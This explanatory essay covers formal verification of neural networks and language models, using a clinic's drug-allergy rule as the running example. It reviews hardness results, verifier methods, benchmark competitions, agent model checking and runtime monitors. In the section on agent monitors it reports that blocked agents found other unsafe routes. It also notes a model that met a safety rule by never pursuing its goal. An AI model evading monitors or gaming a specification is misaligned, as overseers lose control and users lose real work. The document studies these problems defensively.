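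Their proof stores a computer's whole memory in a few numbers between 0 and 1. Each bit becomes a base 4 digit, 1 for a 0 bit and 3 for a 1 bit, so the bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, or about 0.859. For an endless string of bits, the number lies between ⅓ and ½ if its first digit is 1, and between ⅚ and 1 if its first digit is 3. The gap between these ranges lets a few ReLU units read the first digit reliably, even though their output can't jump suddenly. The network uses four numbers. The first holds the memory to the left of the current position, the second holds the rest of the memory and the program's state, and the third holds intermediate results. The fourth becomes positive, and stays positive, if the computation ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3. Without this flag, a verifier might report a starting point that doesn't represent any real computation.

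A language model also runs in a loop, where each forward pass adds a token to the text that the next pass reads. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that idealised softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation a computer can, so no algorithm can predict in every case what they will eventually write. This result doesn't carry over directly to deployed models, which have finite precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that finite-precision transformers cannot carry out every computation. Finite precision is also a concern for the width-4 networks, since a 16-bit number can hold only eight base-4 digits.

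### From classes of networks to one trained model

How much these theorems rule out depends on the class of networks and on the limits.

| Network | Limit | Difficulty | Could a polynomial-time method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | fixed number of inputs | NP-complete | only if P = NP |
| Idealised encoder | text length, in unary | NP-complete | only if P = NP |
| Idealised encoder | text length, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | no |
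| Encoder with arbitrary position embeddings | fixed-width arithmetic | NEXPTIME-hard | no |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | none | EXPSPACE-complete | no |
| Idealised encoder, or softmax transformer with two layers | none | undecidable | no, and neither could any other method |
| Width-4 ReLU network in a loop | none | undecidable | no, and neither could any other method |

NP-complete problems are intractable only if P, the class of problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, differs from NP. Most complexity theorists believe that it does, but nobody has proved it. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which complexity theorists have regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the conjecture is that no polynomial-size circuit that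 uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. Such circuits do exist for the closely related determinant. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two proofs, notes that P versus NP remains unsolved.

The plain "no" entries in the table are proven without relying on any conjecture. Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE both contain those problems, so any problem that is hard for either class has no polynomial-time algorithm.

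These unconditional results require inputs that can be vastly longer than the network's description, which limits their relevance to the clinic. Real language models are much larger than their inputs. Kimi K3, for example, has more than two million parameters for every token in its longest prompt. Any prompt that makes it break the allergy rule is therefore short evidence of a violation, relative to the size of the network, so the clinic's problem belongs to NP. For models with these proportions, the case for intractability depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

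Even a proof that P ≠ NP would settle only the worst case, whereas the clinic has one network. Undecidability can't apply to the clinic's question because the set of possible prompts is finite. A fast program that answers it trivially exists, since either the program that prints "true" or the one that prints "false" is correct. The theorems don't establish how hard it is to find out which.

A particular instance of a hard problem may also be easy. SAT is NP-complete, but programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas from chip design with millions of variables, because they can exploit the structure of those formulas. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. Neural networks have easy cases too. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity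 Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study image classifiers whose weights and activations take only two values. Checking their robustness is NP-complete in general. But if the only permitted change is to cover part of the image with one uniform colour, the output stays constant over whole ranges of colours, so a polynomial-time algorithm can check every colour. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* also gives a polynomial-time method for some transformers with a fixed vocabulary and one final attention head.

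The hardness theorems still mean that a fast method for the clinic's model would have to exploit some property that the hard networks lack. The most obvious candidate difference is that the hard networks depend on exact weights, such as ½ and −1, which training would never produce. If this is the relevant difference, a little random noise in the weights should make the problem easy.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that exact verification remains hard when an adversary designs a ReLU network and random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, then changes every weight. The proof starts from formulas for which it is NP-hard to tell whether all the clauses can be true at once or at most 90% of them can. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output is at least m/60 above the verifier's threshold in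 the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. The total effect of the noise grows more slowly with m than this margin does, so the noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses. Therefore, no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every network of this kind unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, which few theorists believe.

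The networks in this proof still contain a logic puzzle that someone put there, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. But a user can give a capable language model such a puzzle in the prompt, so nobody has to build it into the weights. Suppose the model can reliably check whether a choice of true and false values satisfies a 3-SAT formula. Consider a set of prompts that all list an allergy to amoxicillin, contain the same formula, and ask the model to recommend amoxicillin if the values given in the prompt satisfy the formula. The set has one prompt for each possible choice of values. If the model follows the request, it breaks the allergy rule on at least one of these prompts exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses fits easily into Kimi K3's context, and solvers have failed on some much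 smaller formulas.

This argument assumes that the model checks formulas reliably and follows the request, so it is not a theorem about any existing model. If the model never recommends a listed drug, whatever the prompt asks for, a proof of the allergy rule might not need to consider whether the formula is satisfiable. Such a proof would have to identify what in the weights makes the model ignore the request.

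## How neural network verifiers work and the largest models they handle

Existing verifiers compute a range that contains every possible output for a region of inputs. If that range includes a forbidden output, they divide the problem into smaller cases and compute a range for each. This method can show that a model obeys a rule, but it doesn't explain why. A network with two ReLU units shows how the method works and why the amount of computation grows.

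### Bounding a small network

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

u = x₁ + x₂

v = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(u) + ReLU(v)

The verifier has to prove the rule that y never exceeds 2.5. The rule is true because the largest possible output is 2.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, works forward through the network and computes a lower and an upper bound for each number. Both u and v lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU unit outputs between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4, which doesn't prove the rule. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as unrelated. They can't both reach their maximum, because u is 2 only when x₂ is 1, and v is 2 only when x₂ is −1.

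Linear relaxation keeps track of such connections by bounding each unit with a formula instead of a number. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, so

ReLU(u) ≤ u/2 + 1

The same holds for v. Adding the two formulas gives

y ≤ (u + v)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Because x₂ cancels, the bound falls from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from the straight line, which is too high by 1 when u is 0.

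Many verifiers do the same bookkeeping with zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a list of linear formulas that share the same unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here x₁ and x₂ are the first two unknowns, and each ReLU unit adds a new one, e, to cover its own error:

ReLU(u) = u/2 + 1/2 + e/2

This also gives an upper bound of 3 for y. The lower bound is −1, although y can't be negative.

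To do better, the verifier splits a unit into its two cases. If u is negative, ReLU(u) is 0 and y is at most v/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so the rule holds in this case. If u is zero or positive, ReLU(u) equals u, and the bound is

y ≤ u + v/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

This case needs a second split. If v is also zero or positive, y = u + v = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If v is negative, y = u, which is also at most 2. These cases cover every input, so the verifier has proved the rule.

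This procedure is called branch and bound. It needed three cases instead of four because the bound settled the negative-u case without splitting on v. In the worst case, every split doubles the number of cases. The networks in ACAS Xu, a set of benchmark problems on aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 units, so verifying one could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Because the problem is NP-complete, nobody expects a better splitting order to eliminate exponential growth for all networks. In practice, success depends on bounds tight enough to close most branches early. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations" but finds that they work well in practice.

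Many units never need splitting. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2. Then u lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and v between 0.2 and 0.6. Both units are stable, meaning they stay on the same side of zero throughout the region. Therefore y equals 2x₁, and the bounds are exact. The difficulty of verification depends largely on how many units are unstable in the chosen region, and a smaller region usually has fewer.

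### What transformers add

In a ReLU network, every multiplication has a fixed weight on one side. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If a query number q and a key number k each lie between −1 and 1, their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, which no flat plane can follow closely. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, compare two planes that always lie on or above it. With these ranges, they are

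qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, which the second plane matches exactly, but the first plane gives 3. The reverse holds at q = −1 and k = 1. The leading earlier verifier always used the first plane. Taking the smaller of the two values is never worse than using either plane alone, but the result is not a single linear formula, and carrying both planes through every later operation would make the number of combinations grow exponentially.

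Liu and colleagues use ReLU to express the choice between the planes, since the smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). A verifier can then apply existing ReLU relaxations. In 1,400 robustness tasks on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text, this method was somewhat slower than the earlier verifier but gave tighter results on most tasks.

Attention scores are computed from products of a query number and a key number, and the number of these products grows with the square of the text's length. One layer of GPT-2 small involves 27,648 of them for eight tokens and about 400 million for 1,024 tokens.

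Softmax causes a different problem because its weights must add up to one. Suppose attention averages three tokens with values 0, 4 and 10, and each score lies between 0 and 0.69, so that its exponential lies between 1 and 2. Each weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A verifier that treats the weights as independent must allow 0.5 for both the second and the third token, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If the verifier also requires the weights to add up to one, the worst case is weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the bound falls to 6.2. The true maximum is 6, which occurs when the third score is at its highest and the other two are at their lowest.

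Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the maximum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. If we sort the tokens by value, those above some cut-off have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. For n tokens, the verifier therefore has to compare only about n combinations instead of 2ⁿ. This method substantially improved results on small attention models that classify images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so any further improvement needs information about how the scores vary together or with the values. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) retains some of this information by writing the softmax weights in terms of shared unknowns, so the verifier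 can bound the difference between two weights directly.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from the numbers in a vector and divides them by their standard deviation. This can magnify small changes. The vector (0.1, −0.1) becomes (1, −1), but lowering its first number by 0.3 gives (−0.2, −0.1), which becomes (−1, 1). Layer normalisation also limits how large the numbers can get. Before the layer applies its fixed scaling, no normalised number in a vector of d numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, which is about 27.7 for GPT-2 small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to tighten its bounds. The limit stops the bounds from growing without end, but a verifier can't prove much from bounds as wide as −27.7 to 27.7 alone.

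Each layer starts from the bounds of the one before, so errors compound. If, for illustration, every layer made the range 50% too wide, it would be about 130 times too wide after GPT-2 small's 12 layers and about 2 × 10¹⁶ times too wide after Kimi K3's 93. Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in a four-layer test transformer, where they could not certify anything in the third and fourth layers when they passed bounds from layer to layer. A method that avoids this accumulation came within 7.5 percentage points of the best possible certification rate, as estimated by searching for counterexamples.

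### The 2026 verification competition

The most systematic test of these tools is an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Each instance has a network, a rule and a time limit, such as 20 seconds for a small text classifier or 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The previous year's competition was smaller, with eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

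The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table below gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

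| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 (photo classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (small-photo classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
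| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The photo classifier is about 1,800 times as large as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the photo classifier's instances and only 61.5% of the transformers'. Fifteen of the 18 photo instances took less than 30 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Some of the photo instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units stable.

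A verifier can also split the region of inputs, so the number of inputs matters. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs produces 32 smaller regions, while halving each range for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would produce about 10⁹²⁵. This helps explain why networks with 67 million parameters can be easy to verify when they have only two inputs.

Larger permitted changes also make certification harder, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one such network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN can prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the answer stays correct under changes of that size for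 35.5% of the images. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit.

The vision transformers have only two or three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which applies fixed constants after training and so adds no error to linear bounds. The permitted change was one step out of 255, and the time limit was 100 seconds per instance. The designers had removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which a search found a counterexample, so the 61.5% doesn't describe ordinary images.

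Another tool, ACT, reported that the rule held in all 200 transformer instances, taking about a second on each. This may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. If it were wrong here, probably nobody would notice, because the designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong, including α,β-CROWN with one. Some of these answers were counted as wrong because the tool had not supplied a valid counterexample, and Agate lost hundreds of answers to a late bug in the code that supplies them. Competitors do not yet have to supply a proof that another program can check, so a verdict of "true" is only as reliable as the verifier's own code. The organisers name such proofs as a longer-term goal.

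The competition also includes networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 instances, so such problems can be manageable at this size.

The benchmark closest to the clinic's problem is safeNLP, which includes medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units classifies them. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all the variants' number lists. The verifier had to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs.

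### Certified attention in GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied bounding methods to GPT-2 on eight-token texts. They changed the embeddings instead of the words, letting each number move by up to ε, and checked whether the same token receives the most attention under every such change. Their zonotopes can contain products of the shared unknowns, so multiplying queries by keys adds no new error. They also constrain the softmax weights to add up to one.

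| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Upper limit from search | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | about 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | about 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | about 2,700 seconds |

The upper limit comes from a search for changes that shift attention to another token. One such change rules out certification, so the true rate cannot exceed that limit. The certificates are nearly as good as possible in the first layer, but many cases in the second remain undecided.

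Another test was whether GPT-2 small's next-token prediction stays the same when ε is 0.002. Certification against the 20 most likely tokens succeeded for 45 of 50 texts and took about 18 seconds per text. Against the whole vocabulary, it succeeded for 20 of the 50.

These regions are very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest input with one token replaced. Each region therefore contains infinitely many lists of numbers, but only one corresponds to text a user could type. For ordinary use, one forward pass on that text already gives the answer. The certificates are more useful for studying the network, because they show whether an attention pattern is stable or depends on the exact numbers.

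For instance, an earlier study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues labeled two first-layer attention heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as attending to an earlier occurrence of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. With an ε of 0.0005, they could certify the most-attended token in all 60 sentences for head 0.10, but in only one for head 0.1. With an ε of 0.001, the rates were 95% and zero. The heads also differed when the embeddings were unchanged, with head 0.10 showing the expected pattern in all 60 sentences and head 0.1 in only 36. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they describe the difference as invisible on single inputs, but the certificates do show that head 0.1's attention is much less stable.

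The first-layer results are proofs, but the later ones depend on an estimate. To avoid accumulating error, the method replaces all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation and adds an error term that must cover everything the approximation misses. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that provably bounds this error, but the bound is very loose. For their reported results, they instead measured the error at sampled points and multiplied it by a safety factor, which was 2 for the predictions of GPT-2 small. In a four-layer test model, the proven bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

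They call all of their certificates sound and report that a search over 450 combinations of text and ε found no counterexample. That is good evidence, but a sample can miss the point where the error is largest. By the usual definition of soundness, the multi-layer results, including the second-layer rates and the next-token results, are well-tested estimates, not proofs.

Regions can also include real sentences. For BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, Zhang and colleagues built regions from five paraphrases of a sentence and the mixtures of their embeddings. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ones, and two heads that had looked equally stable before differed on them. Checking only how the model treats the five paraphrases takes five forward passes.

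### Proofs about real numbers and models that round

Rounding affects both the verifier and the network it checks. The verifier's own rounding is easier to handle, because a program can always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is described as accounting for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. This does not remove the difference between the ideal network and the deployed one, which does its own rounding.

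The competition's judges ran into this problem when they checked counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the rules' limits, which changed the rule being checked. Suppose the rule for the two-unit network were that y never exceeds 2, which is true. If the judges let inputs exceed their limits by 0.00001, then x₁ = 1.00001 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.00002. The judges would then have to accept both one tool's proof of the rule and another tool's counterexample to it.

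In 2026, the judges required every input to stay exactly within its limits and recomputed the outputs with one fixed version of the software. If an output broke the rule only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts are reproducible but still depend on the software. An input very close to the boundary may be a counterexample on one machine and not on another.

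Rounding errors in language models can be far larger than this tolerance. In the BlockLock experiments, a change of 0.125 in one logit switched the chosen token. A proof that one token's logit exceeds another's by 0.01 in exact arithmetic would not have ruled out such a switch. To cover a deployed model, a proof must either establish a margin larger than any possible rounding error or account for the machine's arithmetic directly.

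### Models thousands of times larger

Kimi K3 has almost 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium and about 37 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. The photo classifier shows that a large number of parameters does not by itself prevent a proof, so someone may well certify a very small region around one prompt for a model of Kimi K3's size. The GPT-2 results are less encouraging, because going from the small to the medium model multiplied the parameters by about three and the time per text by more than 100, even though ε was half as large. Two measurements can't establish a growth rate, however, and Zhang and colleagues expect better engineering to tighten their second-layer results.

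In these experiments, current tools leave many questions undecided even for transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters, although this doesn't show that verifying a large language model is impossible.

Faster verification would not be enough for the clinic. Its allergy rule is a global property of whole answers, while these certificates are local and cover only attention or a single next token. Even for GPT-2 small, the region would have to be at least 14 times as wide to contain a second prompt.

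## What can be proved by asking a smaller question

Nobody can currently prove the clinic's allergy rule for a complete language model, but researchers have proved weaker claims, a few of which would be useful to a clinic. Each proof leaves something out, such as most of the possible prompts, most of the answer, or the model itself.

### Text that cannot change the answer

The GPT-2 certificates covered tiny changes to the embeddings, almost none of which match text a user could type. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, prove a claim about actual text. They fix a long string at the start of the prompt and one token at the end, and allow any text of up to n tokens in between. The string "overwhelms" the model if the model outputs the same next token whatever that text is.

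The proof compares two numbers. G is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits on one sample prompt, and W is an upper bound on how far any logit can move when the free text changes. The top logit can fall by at most W and any other can rise by at most W, so the top token never changes if

2W < G

One forward pass gives G. To bound W, the method has to show that the free text gets little attention. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the exponentials of the free tokens add up to at most F, and those of the fixed tokens to at least S, the free text's share of the attention is at most

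F / (F + S)

For example, if 20 free tokens have exponentials of at most 2 and 400 fixed tokens have exponentials of at least 1, the free tokens' share is at most 40/440, or about 9%. A longer fixed string makes the share smaller.

Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on news articles and tried fixed strings of up to 500 tokens, including "what is it" repeated many times. Their method accepts arbitrary free text in principle, but the experiments used only reorderings of one passage, from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. Reordering doesn't affect the constants in this model's layer normalisation, which makes the bounds much tighter. For some fixed strings, they proved that no reordering changes the next token. The 24 words of the *Hamlet* passage alone have more than 10²¹ distinct orderings, so such a proof covers many texts.

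The guarantee covers a single token. As the model generated more text, the proof kept working for the *Hamlet* passage after repeated or random strings, but it stopped working after a few tokens for the longer passage and for strings of news sentences. For models with more layers, the bounds are too loose to be useful.

A proof that the clinic's standard instructions overwhelm the model would reveal a problem, because the answer would then start with the same token whichever allergy the prompt listed. Stambler and colleagues suggest using the method this way, to prove that a model must fail at tasks where every token matters.

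### Worlds with few states

Another option is to check every case, as the clinic could with its form, for an agent that makes a series of decisions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses tasks in the form of a Markov decision process, which is a finite list of states with the actions available in each state and the probability of each possible next state.

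In one task, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice from one corner to the opposite corner while avoiding four holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and slips sideways otherwise. A program describes each state in a prompt, the language model answers with a move, and another program extracts the move from the answer. The tool explores only the states these moves can lead to. A model checker, a program that analyses all possible runs of a finite system, then computes the exact probability of falling into a hole. The other tasks are driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading shares without going bankrupt.

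| Task | Language model | States reached | Time | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | Mistral 7B | 4 | 0.5 seconds | 0 |
| Ice | Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 13 seconds | 97% |
| Ice | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 15,276 seconds | 98% |
| Shares | Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 133 seconds | 0 |
| Shares | Llama 3.2 3B | 691 | 678 seconds | 15% |
| Shares | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | unknown | stopped after 5 hours | unknown |

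Running the language models takes nearly all the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state in the ice task. Llama took about one second per state in the share task. At that speed, the clinic could check its 20,000 form prompts in under six hours.

These results are exact, but only for the prompts as written. Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds so that each prompt always gets the same answer, and the agent has no memory of earlier states. Rewording the prompt would mean repeating the verification. The results also depend on the description of the world, so if real ice were more slippery than described, the computed probability would be wrong.

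Mistral gets a perfect score on the ice because it satisfies the rule by staying in a safe corner. It can reach only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start, so it never gets there.

A related tool checks the generated text itself. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from one prompt and build a tree of possible continuations. At each step they keep only the most likely tokens, for example until their combined probability reaches 90%, up to a maximum of three. All other continuations go into a single end state that the tool does not examine. If the tool keeps 90% of the probability at every step, the texts it has examined after ten tokens cover only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability. Even if none of these texts is biased, texts in the other 65% could still be. BEAVER, by contrast, includes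 the unexamined probability in its bounds.

### Translation into automata

A weighted automaton is a much simpler machine than a transformer. It has a finite number of states and one fixed matrix for each token, and it computes the value of a text by multiplying

(start vector) × M(first token) × … × M(last token) × (end vector)

Established algorithms can compare such machines and check their properties, so a faithful translation would let these algorithms be used on language models. To translate a one-layer transformer, Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as a process that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. They then fill in a table with a row and a column for every text of up to θ tokens. Each cell holds the model's output on the row's text followed by the column's text. If scaling and adding r of the rows can produce all the others, an automaton with r states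 matches the model exactly on every text of up to θ tokens.

However, this method takes more work than running the model on every text the guarantee covers. With GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, the table has about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ cells, while the guarantee covers only the 2.5 billion texts of up to two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales exponentially and have not tried it on a real model.

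### Certificates with a confidence level

Sampling takes far less computation and gives a precise statistical bound. Suppose the clinic draws 10,000 prompts at random from its records and finds no bad answers. If the model failed on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model breaks the rule on fewer than 0.03% of prompts like these.

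The 95% describes the test rather than the model, and means that a model with a failure rate above 0.03% would pass at most 5% of the time. A clinic that handles a million prompts a year could still see 300 bad answers. The 0.03% figure also no longer applies if patients start asking different questions.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a more ambitious certificate, a test that compares samples from a language model with an automaton whose behaviour one can verify. The distance between their two distributions of texts is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test should accept if this distance is less than ε and reject if it is more than ε. No finite sample can separate distances just below ε from distances just above it, so a usable version needs separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, with a gap between them.

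Even a correct acceptance permits some violations. If the automaton never recommends a listed drug and ε is 0.01, the model could still recommend one in up to 0.5% of its answers. The required number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts. For texts of up to ten tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, that means at least on the order of 10⁴⁵ samples.

### Checking the action instead of the model

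The clinic can avoid most of these problems by moving the proof outside the model. Suppose the model must answer with a single code from a list of drugs. Let f(x) be the code it gives for prompt x, and let A(x) be the set of drugs that the patient must not have. A short program then decides what the patient sees:

g(x) = f(x) if f(x) is not in A(x), and "ask a doctor" otherwise

Whatever f does, g(x) is never in A(x). This proves the allergy rule for every prompt and every model, including a sabotaged one. The proof requires the program to have the correct set A(x), so someone must have recorded the allergy and listed amoxicillin as a penicillin. The clinic also has to give up free-text answers, since a program can't reliably tell whether a paragraph recommends a drug.

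Developers use similar checks for agents, systems in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions such as database queries or payments. A rule might require the agent to verify a customer's identity before opening their records. A program can check the whole plan in advance, each action just before it happens, or the log afterwards. *AgentSpec* and similar monitors take the second approach, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates as the most mature way to enforce such rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%.

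The survey also reports that these guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A monitor that checks each prescription separately would approve two drugs that are dangerous only in combination. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. In a study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, so its results may not hold for other agents.

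### "Never cause harm"

Beyond the allergy rule, the clinic would presumably like to prove that the model never harms a patient, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that applies to text. "Take two tablets every four hours" is good advice for one drug and dangerous for another, and its effect also depends on who reads it and what they do next. A condition Ψ on the model's output can't capture all of this, so any formal rule is a substitute for the real requirement. If the rule were that the answer must not contain the word "amoxicillin", then "finish the capsules left over from your last infection" would comply even if those capsules were amoxicillin.

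A proof covers only the rule that someone wrote down. Donaldson (2026), who has worked on both formal methods and software testing, points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. Mistral's behaviour on the ice is a small example, because the rule did not require it to reach the goal.

Language models don't yet solve this problem by writing the specifications themselves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Better models will probably translate more accurately, but even an accurate translation of "never cause harm" would leave most of the hard cases undecided, because the original sentence doesn't decide them.

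### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers conclude that people should build systems designed for proof instead of trying to verify finished neural networks. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Under their proposal, AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into ordinary code that comes with a proof, and secure hardware would run only code with such a proof. Humans would keep control of the specifications.

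Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs deployed under this proposal will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They argue that little would be lost, because the advantage of neural networks is in learning, and once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code can run it just as well. This is plausible for sorting a list, but it is much less clear that the knowledge a language model uses to answer a medical question can be written as compact code. They also concede that extracting such knowledge may itself require human-level AI.

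*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, groups several approaches of this kind. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show, with evidence that justifies high confidence, that their systems are safe, as society already requires for critical infrastructure. Because the danger lies in a system's effects on the world, a safety guarantee needs both a specification and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world.

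Critics object mainly to this step. Proofs are about symbols, and a proof about a physical machine is only as good as the description of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers can verify a Mars lander's software, but this proves nothing about the weather on Mars or a faulty transistor. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. Critics reply that predicting whether a new sequence would harm people requires a model of the human body that nobody has, along with data about actual bodies. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

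Defenders of formal verification say that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can choose designs that have proofs. They also say that critics have picked an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens without simulating a body. Some defenders add that physics already has complete laws for everyday conditions, but those laws help little in practice because engineers still rely on measurements and approximations specific to each application.

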